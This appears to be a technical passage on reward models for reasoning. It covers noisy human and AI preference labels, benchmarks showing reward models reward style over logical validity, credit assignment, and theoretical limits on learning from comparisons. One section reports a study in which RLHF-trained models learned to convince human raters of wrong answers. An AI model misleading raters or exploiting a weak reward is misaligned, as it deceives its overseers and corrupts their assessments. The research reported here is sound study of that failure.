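Developers can also buy a small number of human labels and have models produce the rest. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, trained a reward model on 15% of the labels in a dataset and used it to label the remaining pairs. They then retrained the model on the pairs it had labeled with confidence, and repeated the process. The final model came close to one trained on all the original labels, and sometimes did better. The datasets covered chat, summaries and answers to programming questions, not long proofs.

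In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built a family of Bradley–Terry reward models from a much larger mixture of human and AI labels. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million.

The first stage covered about a million pairs. People labelled a small set of these under a detailed protocol. They had to use a search engine to check facts and a language model to run code, but they made the final judgments themselves. Language models labelled a larger set, guided by similar pairs that people had already labelled. The researchers trained a reward model on the AI labels, tested it against the human ones, and searched for new pairs resembling those it got wrong. They repeated this cycle eight times. In the second stage, reward models and language models filtered tens of millions of further pairs without human help.

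In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve on the initial reward model. In a separate comparison, filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by only 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-labelled examples closed 0.9 points of that gap.

Liu and colleagues then varied the information and tools they gave the human annotators. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points, from 71.0 to 71.4. Adding guidance on what to look for in each pair increased the gain to 1.1 points, and the full protocol, which included search engines and other tools, increased it to 3.2. Each condition used different pairs, and reward models trained on these sets already differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment. That difference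 could explain the gain of 0.4 points, but the gain of 3.2 is too large.

Most of the benefit came from careful checking, which also makes human labels expensive. Still, the results show that well-checked preference pairs can teach a reward model something about correctness. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, the eight-billion-parameter model scored 89.3% in mathematics, slightly above OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini at 87.5%. On reasoning questions it scored 75.5%, well below o3-mini's 89.8%. The Skywork models were trained on texts of at most 16,000 tokens, about half the length DeepSeek first allowed its reasoning model to write.

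### The errors in cheap labels

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference labels are noisier than AI labels but less biased. Random errors tend to cancel out as a developer collects more labels, but systematic errors remain. Some systematic errors are easy to correct, such as an AI labeler's tendency to favor an answer because of its position. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of two answers, the smallest AI labeler they tested chose the same position again 56% of the time, and the largest did so 18% of the time. Asking the labeler to compare the answers in both orders largely corrects this bias.

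Missed errors in long solutions are harder to correct. Pandit and colleagues tested 29 AI verifiers on *Hard2Verify*. The best, GPT-5, accepted 94% of correct steps and caught 79% of wrong ones. Llama 3.3 70B accepted 98% of correct steps but caught only 10% of wrong ones. In one solution, a model proved a claim for a single input and then treated it as generally true. The human annotators rejected the step, but an AI verifier accepted it.

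Taking the majority verdict from up to 16 quick runs of a smaller model, gpt-oss-20B, barely improved its step labels, probably because the runs shared many of the same mistakes. Letting the model reason longer helped much more. Pandit and colleagues also found that models better at solving hard problems were generally better at catching errors, so the stronger models released since should miss fewer.

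In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), people checked 450 automatically generated step labels and corrected 46, or about 10%. If errors occurred independently at that rate, about 12% of 20-step solutions would have every step labeled correctly.

An average error rate can also hide large differences between kinds of step. In *PRO-Step* (2026), which concerns systems that search for information before answering, a language model's step labels agreed with the researchers' own 84% of the time. Its agreement with a stronger model's labels was high on steps that gave an answer (kappa 0.82) but close to chance on reasoning steps (kappa 0.12). The researchers attribute the low agreement to how hard it is to decide whether a piece of reasoning adds useful information. Reasoning steps made up only 10% of the comparison, so the 0.12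 figure is uncertain.

Labels from formal proof checkers can err in the opposite direction, by marking valid steps as incorrect. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes labels made by translating each step into the language of the proof checker Lean. One step correctly used the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ, but its translation referred to the relevant theorem in a form that the installed version of Lean's library didn't accept. Lean properly rejected the faulty translation, so the step received the label "incorrect".

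A developer can reduce these errors by having people label only the cases that are difficult for an AI labeler. This saves less than the price difference suggests, because those cases also tend to take people the longest. *RLTHF* (2025), which proposes such a method, notes that these cases are often the most important for training a model on specialised tasks. Sending only uncertain cases to people would also miss any invalid step that the AI labeler confidently accepted.

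## Reward for appearance instead of logical validity

Each preference label records which answer won but not why, and collecting more labels doesn't supply the reason. A reward model can therefore learn any feature that winning answers tend to share. Correct solutions are often also orderly and detailed, so a reward model that scores only those qualities will match most of the labels without checking the steps.

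Reward models favor appearance over logical validity partly because the people who label the data reward good presentation, and partly because the labels are only pairwise comparisons. Freezing the reward model doesn't cause the problem, since most of the tests below use fixed sets of answers, and reward models fail them before any policy has trained on their scores.

### How appearance can fit the labels

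*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives two solutions to a problem that asks where tan(arccos(x²)) is defined. The tangent is undefined at π/2, and arccos(x²) equals π/2 when x = 0, so the correct solution allows every x from −1 to 1 except 0. The wrong solution has similar headings and much of the same wording. It includes the line arccos(0) = π/2, but then rules out x² = 1 instead of x² = 0. That conclusion doesn't follow from the line before it, and the error isn't visible in the layout.

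Suppose a training set contains 100 pairs, each with one correct and one wrong solution. Raters chose the correct, longer solution in 80 pairs, the correct, shorter one in 10, and the wrong, longer one in the last 10 because they missed its error. The rules "choose the correct solution" and "choose the longer solution" each agree with 90 of the labels, so the labels don't favour either rule. Length is also much easier for a neural network to detect than validity.

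Perfect raters would only partly solve the problem, because a reward model can learn to reward appearance even from labels that record correctness. The raters would choose the correct solution in all 100 pairs, but it would also be the longer solution in 80 of them. A reward model that had learned only to prefer longer solutions would therefore reach 80% accuracy, and only the other 20 pairs would provide evidence against that rule.

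Reward models can also miss much simpler errors. In an example from Liu, Yao and colleagues, a reward model scored three short answers about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment that illustrates quantum superposition. The correct answer scored 4.48, and a version that wrongly replaced "superposition" with "entanglement" scored 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66. Under these scores, a policy would gain more reward by padding the wrong answer (0.19) than by correcting it (about 0.01).

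### RewardBench and RewardMATH

Reward models looked very good at maths on RewardBench, a widely used test set from 2024. Each item in its maths section pairs a correct solution with a wrong one, and a reward model passes if it scores the correct one higher. Guessing would give 50%, but many models scored about 95% or more.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, found a flaw in these pairs, which is that people wrote the correct solutions and GPT-4 wrote the wrong ones. People often skip steps, so their solutions are typically shorter and less detailed, and a reward model could tell the two apart by style. If style does explain the high scores, the models weren't simply rewarding length, because the correct solution was usually the shorter one. Kim and colleagues also cite findings that about 20% of the annotations in PRM800K,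 the step-labelled dataset behind these pairs, are wrong.

Their replacement, RewardMATH, uses a correct solution that GPT-4 has rewritten to bring its style closer to that of the wrong ones. It also increases the number of wrong solutions per problem to nine, drawn from 14 models, according to *Confidence as a Reward* (2025). A reward model passes only if it scores the correct solution above all nine, which would happen 10% of the time by chance.

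*AceMath* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares scores on both tests. Most earlier reward models scored about 30% or less on RewardMATH. The same Nvidia team also trained the two AceMath models in the table.

| Reward model | Training labels | RewardBench maths | RewardMATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | General preferences | 98.7% | 20.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | General preferences | 96.9% | 22.2% |
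| InternLM2-7B-reward | General preferences | 94.9% | 37.3% |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | Correctness, by step | 94.4% | 17.2% |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B | Correctness, by step | 78.5% | 51.3% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | Correctness, in pairs | 92.6% | 57.8% |
| AceMath-72B-RM | Correctness, in pairs | 97.1% | 68.9% |

The increase from one wrong solution to nine explains only part of the fall. On RewardBench, the Skywork-Reward model misranked 3.1% of pairs. If it misranked each of the nine wrong solutions at the same rate, it would make a mistake on at most 28% of problems (9 × 3.1%) and score at least 72%. It scored 22%, so the individual comparisons must be much harder for it. Some of the extra difficulty may come from subtler errors in the wrong solutions, so the fall doesn't measure the effect of style alone.

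Language models used as judges did no better. GPT-4o scored 26.0% on RewardMATH and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 15.3%. Kim and colleagues found that most models outside the GPT-4 family scored close to zero because they gave the right and wrong solutions the same rating.

The AceMath models help to separate the effect of the labels' source from that of their format. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained them with a Bradley–Terry loss on pairs of right and wrong solutions, and found that classifying solutions as right or wrong worked slightly less well. A model trained on pairs can therefore score well on RewardMATH. The 7-billion-parameter version also did far better than preference models of similar size, though it had the advantage of starting from a model specialised in mathematics. Correctness labels alone are not enough, since Math-Shepherd scored only 17.2%. Liu, Chen and colleagues credit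 part of their result to training on solutions from 14 different models, which makes any single style a less reliable guide to correctness.

They also measured the practical effect with a best-of-8 test across seven sets of problems. Majority voting, which takes the most common final answer and needs no reward model, was right 65.0% of the time. Four general preference reward models did worse, scoring between 61.3% and 62.8%. AceMath-7B-RM reached 67.4% and AceMath-72B-RM 69.5%. A perfect selector would have reached 77.2%.

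### Separating style from correctness

RM-Bench isolates the effect of style. GPT-4o wrote several solutions to each maths problem, and Liu, Yao and colleagues kept one with the right final answer and one with a wrong answer for 529 problems. GPT-4o then produced three versions of each solution: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with headings and other formatting. Within each style, the right and wrong solutions were almost equally long. The concise versions, for example, averaged 319 and 321 tokens.

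Each problem has three correct and three wrong versions of a solution, and pairing each correct version with each wrong one gives nine comparisons. The styles match in three comparisons, the correct solution is more elaborate in three, and the wrong solution is more elaborate in three. The table shows how often six reward models scored the correct solution higher. The four Tulu models share a starting model and differ mainly in their preference data.

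| Reward model | Correct solution more elaborate | Same style | Wrong solution more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 87.6% | 65.9% | 28.4% |
| InternLM2-7B-reward | 75.5% | 71.6% | 67.0% |
| Tulu 13B, Chatbot Arena votes | 88.1% | 50.9% | 13.9% |
| Tulu 13B, Stack Exchange votes | 85.8% | 51.2% | 15.9% |
| Tulu 13B, Anthropic crowdworkers | 70.6% | 56.3% | 36.0% |
| Tulu 13B, GPT-4 rankings | 32.1% | 47.8% | 63.6% |

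The influence of style and correctness can be roughly estimated by converting each percentage to log-odds and assuming that the two influences add. For the Skywork model, the log-odds are 1.95 when style favours the correct solution and −0.93 when it favours the wrong one. Half the sum, 0.51, is the influence of correctness, and half the difference, 1.44, is the influence of style. Style therefore counted nearly three times as much as correctness. With style equal, these figures predict a score of 63%, close to the actual 65.9%. For InternLM2-7B, the same calculation gives 0.92 for correctness and only 0.21 for style, so a preference reward model can largely resist the influence of style.

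The results for the Tulu models suggest that the bias comes from the labels. The model trained on Chatbot Arena votes did no better than chance when the answers' styles matched. It scored 88.1% and 13.9% in the other columns almost entirely because it favored elaborate answers. The model trained on GPT-4's rankings had the opposite preference and also failed to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. All four models were trained on general conversation, so their failure at mathematics is unsurprising. A policy trained on their scores would still receive a strong and consistent reward for style.

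A separate score for correctness didn't solve the problem. Nvidia's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward rates correctness and verbosity separately. Its correctness scores distinguished good answers from bad ones on safety questions, but the scores of right and wrong answers overlapped heavily in mathematics and code.

RM-Bench covers only length and formatting, and it checks only the final answer of a maths solution. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues tested other irrelevant changes in *reWordBench* and found that minor changes to the input sometimes pushed the accuracy of leading reward models well below chance. Training a model to give paraphrases similar scores roughly halved the drop in accuracy on one set of difficult chat questions.

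### Newer preference models

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) takes most of its prompts from real conversations with chatbots. Its maths section has 183 prompts, each with one correct answer and three wrong ones, so guessing would give a score of 25%. The researchers checked the answers by hand.

The original Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.8%. Its successor, Skywork-Reward-V2, has the same number of parameters but was trained on the large, carefully checked mixture of human and AI preference labels described in the previous section. It scored 77.6% in mathematics and ranked first across all subjects, so better preference data seem to have reduced the fault considerably.

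Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a judge, scored higher still, at 89.8%. A judge can work through the problem before choosing, whereas an ordinary reward model outputs a number immediately. But Claude Opus 4 scored only 74.9% as a judge, so writing out an assessment doesn't guarantee a better result. With 183 prompts, each score has a standard error of about two to three percentage points. Chance could easily explain the gap between Claude and Skywork-Reward-V2, but not the 12-point gap between Skywork-Reward-V2 and Gemini.

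These scores measure accuracy on fixed answers, and Malik and colleagues warn that the highest-scoring reward model isn't always the best for training a policy.

### When people reward the wrong answer

The raters themselves may be responding to appearance. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage or solved a programming problem. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading task and 18 on the programming task.

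A later critique on the discussion forum LessWrong disputes the cause. It argues that mistakes in the training setup made the reward unusually easy to exploit, so the result may be weak evidence about RLHF as developers normally practise it. If the critique is right, the experiment still suggests that a policy trained on a poor reward can produce errors that people fail to notice, but it doesn't show that ordinary RLHF has this effect or how large the effect would be.

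The experts who graded competition solutions for *Hard2Verify* took 90 minutes on average, so a rater with ten minutes has to rely more on how a solution reads. When that rater accepts a persuasive error, the reward model is trained on the mistaken label and learns to favour the same kind of persuasion.

### The same weakness in models trained on correctness

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested three process reward models and one outcome reward model in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*. All four had learned from correctness labels instead of preferences.

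The first experiment measured how much the scores of 32 solutions to each problem changed when the input was altered. Some alterations deleted the question, swapped it for one from another problem, or replaced its numbers with random ones. Others removed half of the solution's steps, or everything except the final answer. Deleting the question changed the scores least. Among the alterations to the question, replacing the numbers changed the scores most, especially on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

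The second experiment measured the effect on best-of-N selection. The table gives average accuracy over four problem sets. The strong policy was a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, used with a small process reward model. The weak policy had one billion parameters and was used with the outcome reward model.

| What the reward model received | Strong policy, best of 16 | Weak policy, best of 8 |
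|---|---|---|
| No reward model used | 64.4% | 24.8% |
| Question and whole solution | 66.5% | 35.2% |
| Solution without the question | 66.1% | 32.2% |
| Solution with another problem's question | 65.4% | 24.0% |
| Question and second half of the solution | 65.5% | 32.2% |
| Question and first half of the solution | 64.6% | 32.6% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models check whether a solution is internally consistent and largely ignore whether it answers the question. The often-quoted comparison, 66.1% without the question against 66.5% with it, is weaker evidence than it looks. With the strong policy, the reward model added only 2.1 points in total, so no alteration could have lowered the score by much more than that. With the weak policy, it added 10.4 points, and deleting the question removed 3.0 of them. The question may have mattered more in that case because a weak policy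 misreads problems more often.

Some of these results also have a harmless explanation. A solution usually repeats the numbers in the question, so a reward model can often infer the problem from the solution alone. The random numbers went only into the question, so a correct solution no longer matched its problem, and a good verifier should change its score in that case. The large changes in score suggest that the models do compare the solution with the question when they have both.

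Even so, a consistent solution can solve the wrong problem. In the streaming example from the first section, the solution did this by overlooking the word "each". Nobody could find that mistake without reading the question, and a reward model that relies mainly on the solution will tend to miss it. All four of these models learned from correctness labels, so replacing preference labels with correctness labels doesn't remove the fault.

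### Judges and invalid steps

Most of these benchmarks define correctness by the final answer. *FluffInjector*, a 2026 benchmark, tests the steps themselves. It replaces 25% to 40% of the steps in a sound chain of reasoning with remarks that sound careful but don't advance the argument, such as "Let's slow down and check our negatives here". The number of steps and the final answer stay the same, so a judge can find the fault only by noticing that part of the argument is missing.

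GPT-4.1 accepted 37.4% of the damaged reasoning chains. A verifier trained on examples of this kind accepted 2.7% and judged 97.3% of all chains correctly. Training can therefore reduce this weakness, at least for one known kind of damage. The result doesn't show whether the same verifier would catch a false step that looks like a real inference. The test also used language models as judges, not preference reward models that output a single score.

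Process reward models have a similar problem. *Reward Under Attack* reports that leading ones gave high scores to text that merely sounded like careful reasoning, and often failed to detect steps that the researchers had deliberately corrupted.

Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRewardBench*, used formal proofs, where a program can settle whether an argument is valid. They paired 250 correct proofs in the proof checker Lean with wrong versions. The wrong versions came in five kinds, with 50 pairs of each:

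- proofs with one small but damaging change
- faulty proofs with comments that defend the faulty reasoning
- Python code in place of a proof
- proofs with mistakes typical of language models
- long, sophisticated-looking proofs that fail

When models scored each proof separately, Claude Opus 4.5 did best, giving the correct proof the higher score in 70.1% of pairs. When models compared the two proofs directly, they had to choose correctly in both presentation orders. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 59.8% of pairs, compared with 25% expected from random guessing. It had also written many of the faulty proofs, which may have affected its results.

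Five open models trained specifically as judges rejected the Python code in 80% to 100% of pairs, a task that requires only recognising the language. But they scored between 0% and 22% on the long faulty proofs, worse than guessing. A judge can score that low by always choosing the first proof, or by consistently choosing the longer, wrong one. Ulusan and colleagues conclude that preference training had taught these judges to notice surface differences, but not to follow a formal argument.

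Models built to write Lean proofs did even worse, with a best score of 24.4% in direct comparisons. One chose the correct proof 94.9% of the time when it came first and 9.8% when it came second. Ulusan and colleagues suggest that these models were trained to produce correct proofs, with little training in finding errors.

A judge can also reach a correct verdict through poor reasoning. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) estimates that 20% to 30% of correct preference verdicts from generative reward models come with flawed critiques.

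### A preference model that did well

Some preference reward models rarely score a wrong solution above a correct one on familiar problems. In *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs*, Dokmeci, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared several leading models on GSM8K. Each reward model scored a language model's solution and the dataset's reference solution. With the best one, Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a wrong solution outscored the reference in only 3.11% of cases. On 4,919 problems from a harder collection, the figure was 2.76%.

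The 3% error rate seems to count all the solutions, including the correct ones, although the error can occur only when a wrong solution outscores the reference. Dokmeci and colleagues' main model, Llama 3.1 8B, solves 76.1% of GSM8K problems. If it wrote the solutions in this test, about 24% of them were wrong, and roughly 13% of those outscored the reference. An error rate of 13% is still respectable, but less impressive than 3%.

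The test also shares a weakness with RewardBench. People wrote the GSM8K reference solutions and a model wrote the others, so style could have helped the reward model tell them apart. Errors are also easier to spot in school problems than in long proofs, because school problems need only a few steps. A reward model can therefore do well on GSM8K and still fail seriously on RewardMATH or RM-Bench.

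Dokmeci and colleagues judged correctness by checking final answers instead of relying on the reward model. They generated five solutions to each problem and kept problems with two or three correct solutions. They then used the reward model's scores to form a preference pair from the highest-scoring correct solution and the highest-scoring wrong one, which makes a high score less useful as a guide to which solution was preferred. Training on such pairs, with solutions that took varied approaches, raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 76.1% to 83.2%.

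## What a single comparison cannot express

A comparison of two whole solutions doesn't show where the losing solution went wrong or how much better the winner is. Because the label format omits this information, a reward model trained on such comparisons would lack it even if the raters never made mistakes and the developer kept retraining the model on as many new comparisons as necessary.

### Where the error is

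Suppose a rater compares a correct solution with a 20-step solution that first goes wrong at step 12, where it divides by a quantity that could be zero. Steps 13 to 20 follow correctly from the result. The rater chooses the correct solution. This label has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit of information. Finding the first error means picking one of 21 possibilities (any of the 20 steps, or no error), which takes log₂ 21, or about 4.4 bits, if all are equally likely.

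The label also depends on the other solution in the pair. If the other solution had gone wrong at step 3, the rater might reasonably have preferred the one that failed at step 12. Training would then raise the score of that whole solution, including the false step.

The reward model gives the whole solution one number, and a solution that failed at step 2 could receive the same number. Policy training then applies it to every step. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning for language models, the update from one solution is

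(R − b) × [∇ log π(step 1) + ∇ log π(step 2) + … + ∇ log π(step 20)]

Here R is the reward, b is a baseline such as the average reward for that prompt, and each ∇ log π term is the change to the policy that would make that step more likely. If the failed solution scores 1 below the baseline, the multiplier is −1 for all twenty terms, so the update discourages the eleven sound steps just like the false one. *Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which actions earned a reward.

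Sampling more solutions partly solves this. Suppose the policy writes a second solution with the same first eleven steps and a correct step 12, and the two solutions earn rewards of 0 and 1. The baseline is 0.5, so the multipliers are −0.5 and +0.5. The updates to the eleven shared steps cancel, and the policy becomes more likely to write the correct step 12. In practice, two solutions rarely share eleven steps word for word, so the updates cancel only on average over many samples. PPO reduces the noise by training another model to predict the final score from a partial solution, but that model learns from the same final scores.

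Rewards for correctness can also leave out which step went wrong. Marking a whole solution right or wrong, like a single comparison, provides at most one bit of information, yet DeepSeek successfully trained R1-Zero on such marks. The lack of information about where errors occur therefore makes learning less efficient but doesn't prevent it.

Raters can also compare single steps. A rater who compared two versions of step 12 would produce a label about that step. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) mainly analyses comparisons between two complete sequences of actions, but its results extend to comparisons of single actions. Process reward models address the problem more directly by scoring each step.

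### Choosing a strategy by election

Even a rater who compared single steps would not record how much better the chosen one was. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) study how this missing information can limit post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. As a simplification, they assume that the pretrained model already contains a fixed set of strategies, such as answering directly or repeatedly checking its work, and that post-training only changes which strategy the model uses for which query.

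The model converts a query into an internal representation, which determines the strategy. Queries far outnumber representations, so the model has to treat many different queries alike. Zhao and colleagues cite evidence that post-training mostly strengthens existing abilities, including a finding that reinforcement learning on a single example can improve reasoning. They acknowledge that researchers still debate the point.

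In this picture, each strategy has a utility on each query, a number that measures how good its answer is. For every query, a labeler reports without error which of any two strategies has the higher utility. The developer must use these rankings to choose one strategy for a group of queries. This is the same problem as an election in which the queries are voters and the strategies are candidates.

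RLHF corresponds to a voting rule called the *Borda count*. With three candidates, each voter gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their last. Zhao and colleagues credit the connection to *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023). The connection follows from how the Bradley–Terry model fits data. At the best fit, the model predicts as many wins for each strategy as it actually had. If raters compare every pair equally often, a strategy with more wins therefore gets a higher score, and its wins are its Borda points.

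The following numbers show how the count can go wrong.

| Strategy | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total utility | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 + 2 + 0 = 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 + 0 + 2 = 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |

Suppose the model can't distinguish the three queries and must use one strategy for all of them. A wins the Borda count, although C has the highest total utility. These numbers fit a general example from Zhao and colleagues, in which A, B and C also get 4, 2 and 3 Borda points and have total utilities of 2, 1 and 2 − 2α + β. C has the highest total whenever 2α is less than β, and here α is 0.1 and β is 0.6. Social choice theorists call C a compromise candidate because it is nobody's favourite but serves everyone fairly well.

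Giving the reward model the query doesn't help if the policy still has to use one strategy for every query. If the comparisons contain no errors, the reward model learns only the order of the strategies on each query. If it spaces their scores evenly, at 1, 0 and −1, the totals are 1 for A, 0 for C and −1 for B, so A still has the highest total.

A different voting rule wouldn't solve the problem either. If C's utilities were 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6, every comparison would have the same result, but C's total would be 0.8 and A would be the best choice. A method that uses only the comparisons can't distinguish the two situations, so it can't reliably choose the best strategy in both.

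### How large the loss can be

Social choice theorists measure this kind of loss by its *distortion*:

distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility of the chosen policy

In the example, the distortion is 2.4/2, or 1.2, which is fairly mild. Zhao and colleagues prove that it can be much worse. For any pretrained model and any method of learning from error-free comparisons, there are utilities for which

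distortion ≥ c√m

where m is the number of strategies and c is a positive constant. The theorem assumes that queries greatly outnumber both strategies and representations. It holds even if the utilities on each query must add up to 1, which prevents a few queries from dominating the total.

A simplified version of the proof, with 100 strategies, goes as follows.

1. Divide the queries into ten equal groups so that, whatever representations the model learns, each one covers about the same number of queries from every group. A random division has a positive chance of achieving this, so a suitable division must exist.
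2. Let the queries in group 1 rank strategy 1 first, those in group 2 rank strategy 2 first, and so on, with a fixed order for the remaining strategies. These rankings determine all the labels, and therefore the policy that the method produces.
3. For any representation, the policy must use at least one of the ten favourite strategies with probability 1/10 or less.
4. Choose utilities that agree with the labels but make this neglected strategy important. For the tenth of the queries that rank it first, it is worth almost 1 and the other strategies almost 0. For the rest, every strategy is worth about 1/100.

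The policy's average utility is then at most about 1/10 × 1/10 + 9/10 × 1/100, or 0.019. A policy that always used the neglected strategy would average 1/10 + 9/10 × 1/100, or 0.109. The distortion is therefore about 0.109 / 0.019, or 5.7. By the same calculation, the distortion with m strategies and √m groups grows in proportion to √m.

Zhao and colleagues also consider noisy labels. They suppose that raters choose A over B with probability

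u(A) / (u(A) + u(B))

where u is utility. Under this rule, the distortion can grow in proportion to m itself, apart from logarithmic factors. The votes depend only on the ratio of the utilities, so A wins 90% of the time whether the utilities are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.009 and 0.001. Nothing in the votes shows that the choice matters 100 times as much in one case as in the other.

This rule is still a Bradley–Terry model, but its scores are the logarithms of utilities. Multiplying every utility on a prompt by 100 adds the same constant to every score, which doesn't change the Bradley–Terry loss. The larger bound also depends on dropping the requirement that utilities sum to 1, which lets some queries matter far more than others.

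### Backtracking as a compromise candidate

Zhao and colleagues argue that good reasoning habits often resemble strategy C. Their main example is *backtracking*, in which a model returns to an earlier step to check or redo it. Backtracking wastes time on an easy problem but can rescue a solution to a hard one, and a model often can't tell in advance whether a problem is easy or hard. The researchers examined DeepSeek-R1's answers to ten questions and found that most of the backtracking was unnecessary.

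They also used 25 questions to test how damage to a model's own reasoning affected its accuracy. Inserting the word "not" every 100 tokens reduced the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, from 40% to 28%. A model of the same size trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning stayed at 56%. Deleting a few characters every 100 tokens reduced accuracy to 24% for the chat model and 48% for the second model. The standard errors are about four percentage points, so the chat model's losses are probably real. But the test doesn't isolate the effect of backtracking, because the second model also learned other habits from DeepSeek-R1.

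Zhao and colleagues then asked whether annotators would reward backtracking. They took questions from MATH, a set of competition problems, and LiveBench, a broader test. The paper's main text gives the total as 50 questions, but its appendix lists 50 from each source. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote ten answers to each question, and the researchers discarded those with a wrong final answer. Where possible, they paired a remaining answer that backtracked with one that didn't. Another language model, usually Gemini 2.0 Pro, acted as the annotator.

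The annotator received either instructions modelled on those for InstructGPT or a short request to choose the better solution. The main test paired the shortest direct answer with the longest backtracking one. A second version used the shortest answer of each kind, to reduce the effect of length. The table gives the share of choices for the direct answer first, then for the backtracking one.

| Test | Instructions | LiveBench | MATH |
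|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | Standard | 52% to 41% | 78% to 22% |
| Main test | Short | 70% to 30% | 94% to 6% |
| Shortest answers of each kind | Standard | 56% to 44% | 72% to 28% |
| Shortest answers of each kind | Short | 70% to 30% | 78% to 22% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking as annotator | Standard | 74% to 19% | 72% to 28% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking as annotator | Short | 78% to 19% | 78% to 22% |

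The direct answer won every time, but the samples were small. Zhao and colleagues don't give the number of pairs, though the LiveBench percentages all fit a total of 27. If there were 27 pairs, 52% to 41% means 14 choices to 11, which is little evidence of a preference. The 70% to 30% split means 19 to 8, and chance alone would produce one at least that uneven about one time in 20.

The set-up may also have favoured the direct answers. The short instructions told the annotator that both solutions were correct, which left much less reason to value checking. The standard instructions discouraged overly long or rambling answers. The researchers also sampled from Gemini 2.0 Flash with unusually high randomness to get varied answers. One published backtracking answer identifies a contradiction but keeps the original arrangement and concludes that everything fits. An annotator could dislike that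 answer without disliking backtracking in general.

A simulated annotator can show that plausible labelling instructions lead at least one judge to penalise backtracking, but not that people would make the same choices. In the RM-Bench tests, reward models trained on human votes and those trained on GPT-4's rankings had opposite preferences on length and formatting, so human and AI annotators may differ over backtracking too.

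The experiment also covers only cases where both strategies succeed. Suppose, with invented success rates, that both strategies solve 80% of a set of easy problems, only backtracking solves another 15%, and neither solves the last 5%. Annotators choose the direct answer in 78% of the pairs where both are right, always choose a right answer over a wrong one, and split evenly when both are wrong. Backtracking then wins 0.22 × 80% + 15% + 2.5%, or about 35% of comparisons. A reward model that pools these comparisons will favour the direct strategy, even though backtracking solves more problems.

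On harder problems, the result can reverse. If both strategies solve 20%, only backtracking solves another 40%, and neither solves the rest, backtracking wins about 64% of comparisons. Preference labels would then reinforce backtracking. The danger Zhao and colleagues describe is therefore greatest when most training problems are easy enough to solve without backtracking.

### What noisy votes can reveal

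The main reply to these theorems is that real raters' inconsistency carries information. If the usual Bradley–Terry model is right, the size of the difference in reward between two options can be estimated from enough votes on the same pair.

Wang and colleagues turn this idea into a training method. They compare a new solution with a fixed reference solution many times and convert the share of votes into a reward, which an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then uses. The method collects new comparisons only when the earlier ones leave the reward uncertain. They prove that the method finds a nearly optimal policy, and that the number of comparisons doesn't grow with the number of solutions the algorithm samples.

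Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, show that the standard fit converges on the true reward if that reward is a weighted sum of known features. But a policy trained on the fitted reward can still perform badly. They get better policies from a pessimistic version of the fit if the data cover the relevant answers well enough.

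These positive results require noise in the raters' choices. Wang and colleagues give an example in which raters always prefer outcome 1 to outcome 2, and outcome 2 to outcome 3. A risky action leads to outcome 1 or outcome 3 with equal probability, and a safe action always leads to outcome 2. The safe action is better if the three outcomes are worth 0.5, 0 and −1, but the risky one is better if they are worth 1, 0 and −0.5. The raters make the same choices in both cases, so their choices cannot show which action is better.

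The developer also has to know the curve that connects utilities to votes. In a second example from Wang and colleagues, outcome 1 beats outcome 2 in 70% of votes, outcome 2 beats outcome 3 in 80%, and outcome 1 beats outcome 3 in 90.3%. The usual logistic curve fits these votes if the outcomes are worth 0.847, 0 and −1.386, and another curve fits them if the values are 0.2, 0 and −0.3. Suppose a risky action leads to outcome 1 with probability 0.61 and otherwise to outcome 3. Its average value is about −0.02 under the logistic curve and 0.005 under the other, so the two curves disagree about whether it beats a safe action worth 0. (The published proof has the two probabilities the wrong way round, which would make the safe action better under both curves.)

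A wrong choice in this example loses only about 1% of the difference between the best and worst outcomes, so failing to identify the best policy can be almost harmless. Zhao and colleagues strengthen the result by showing that the loss can also be large.

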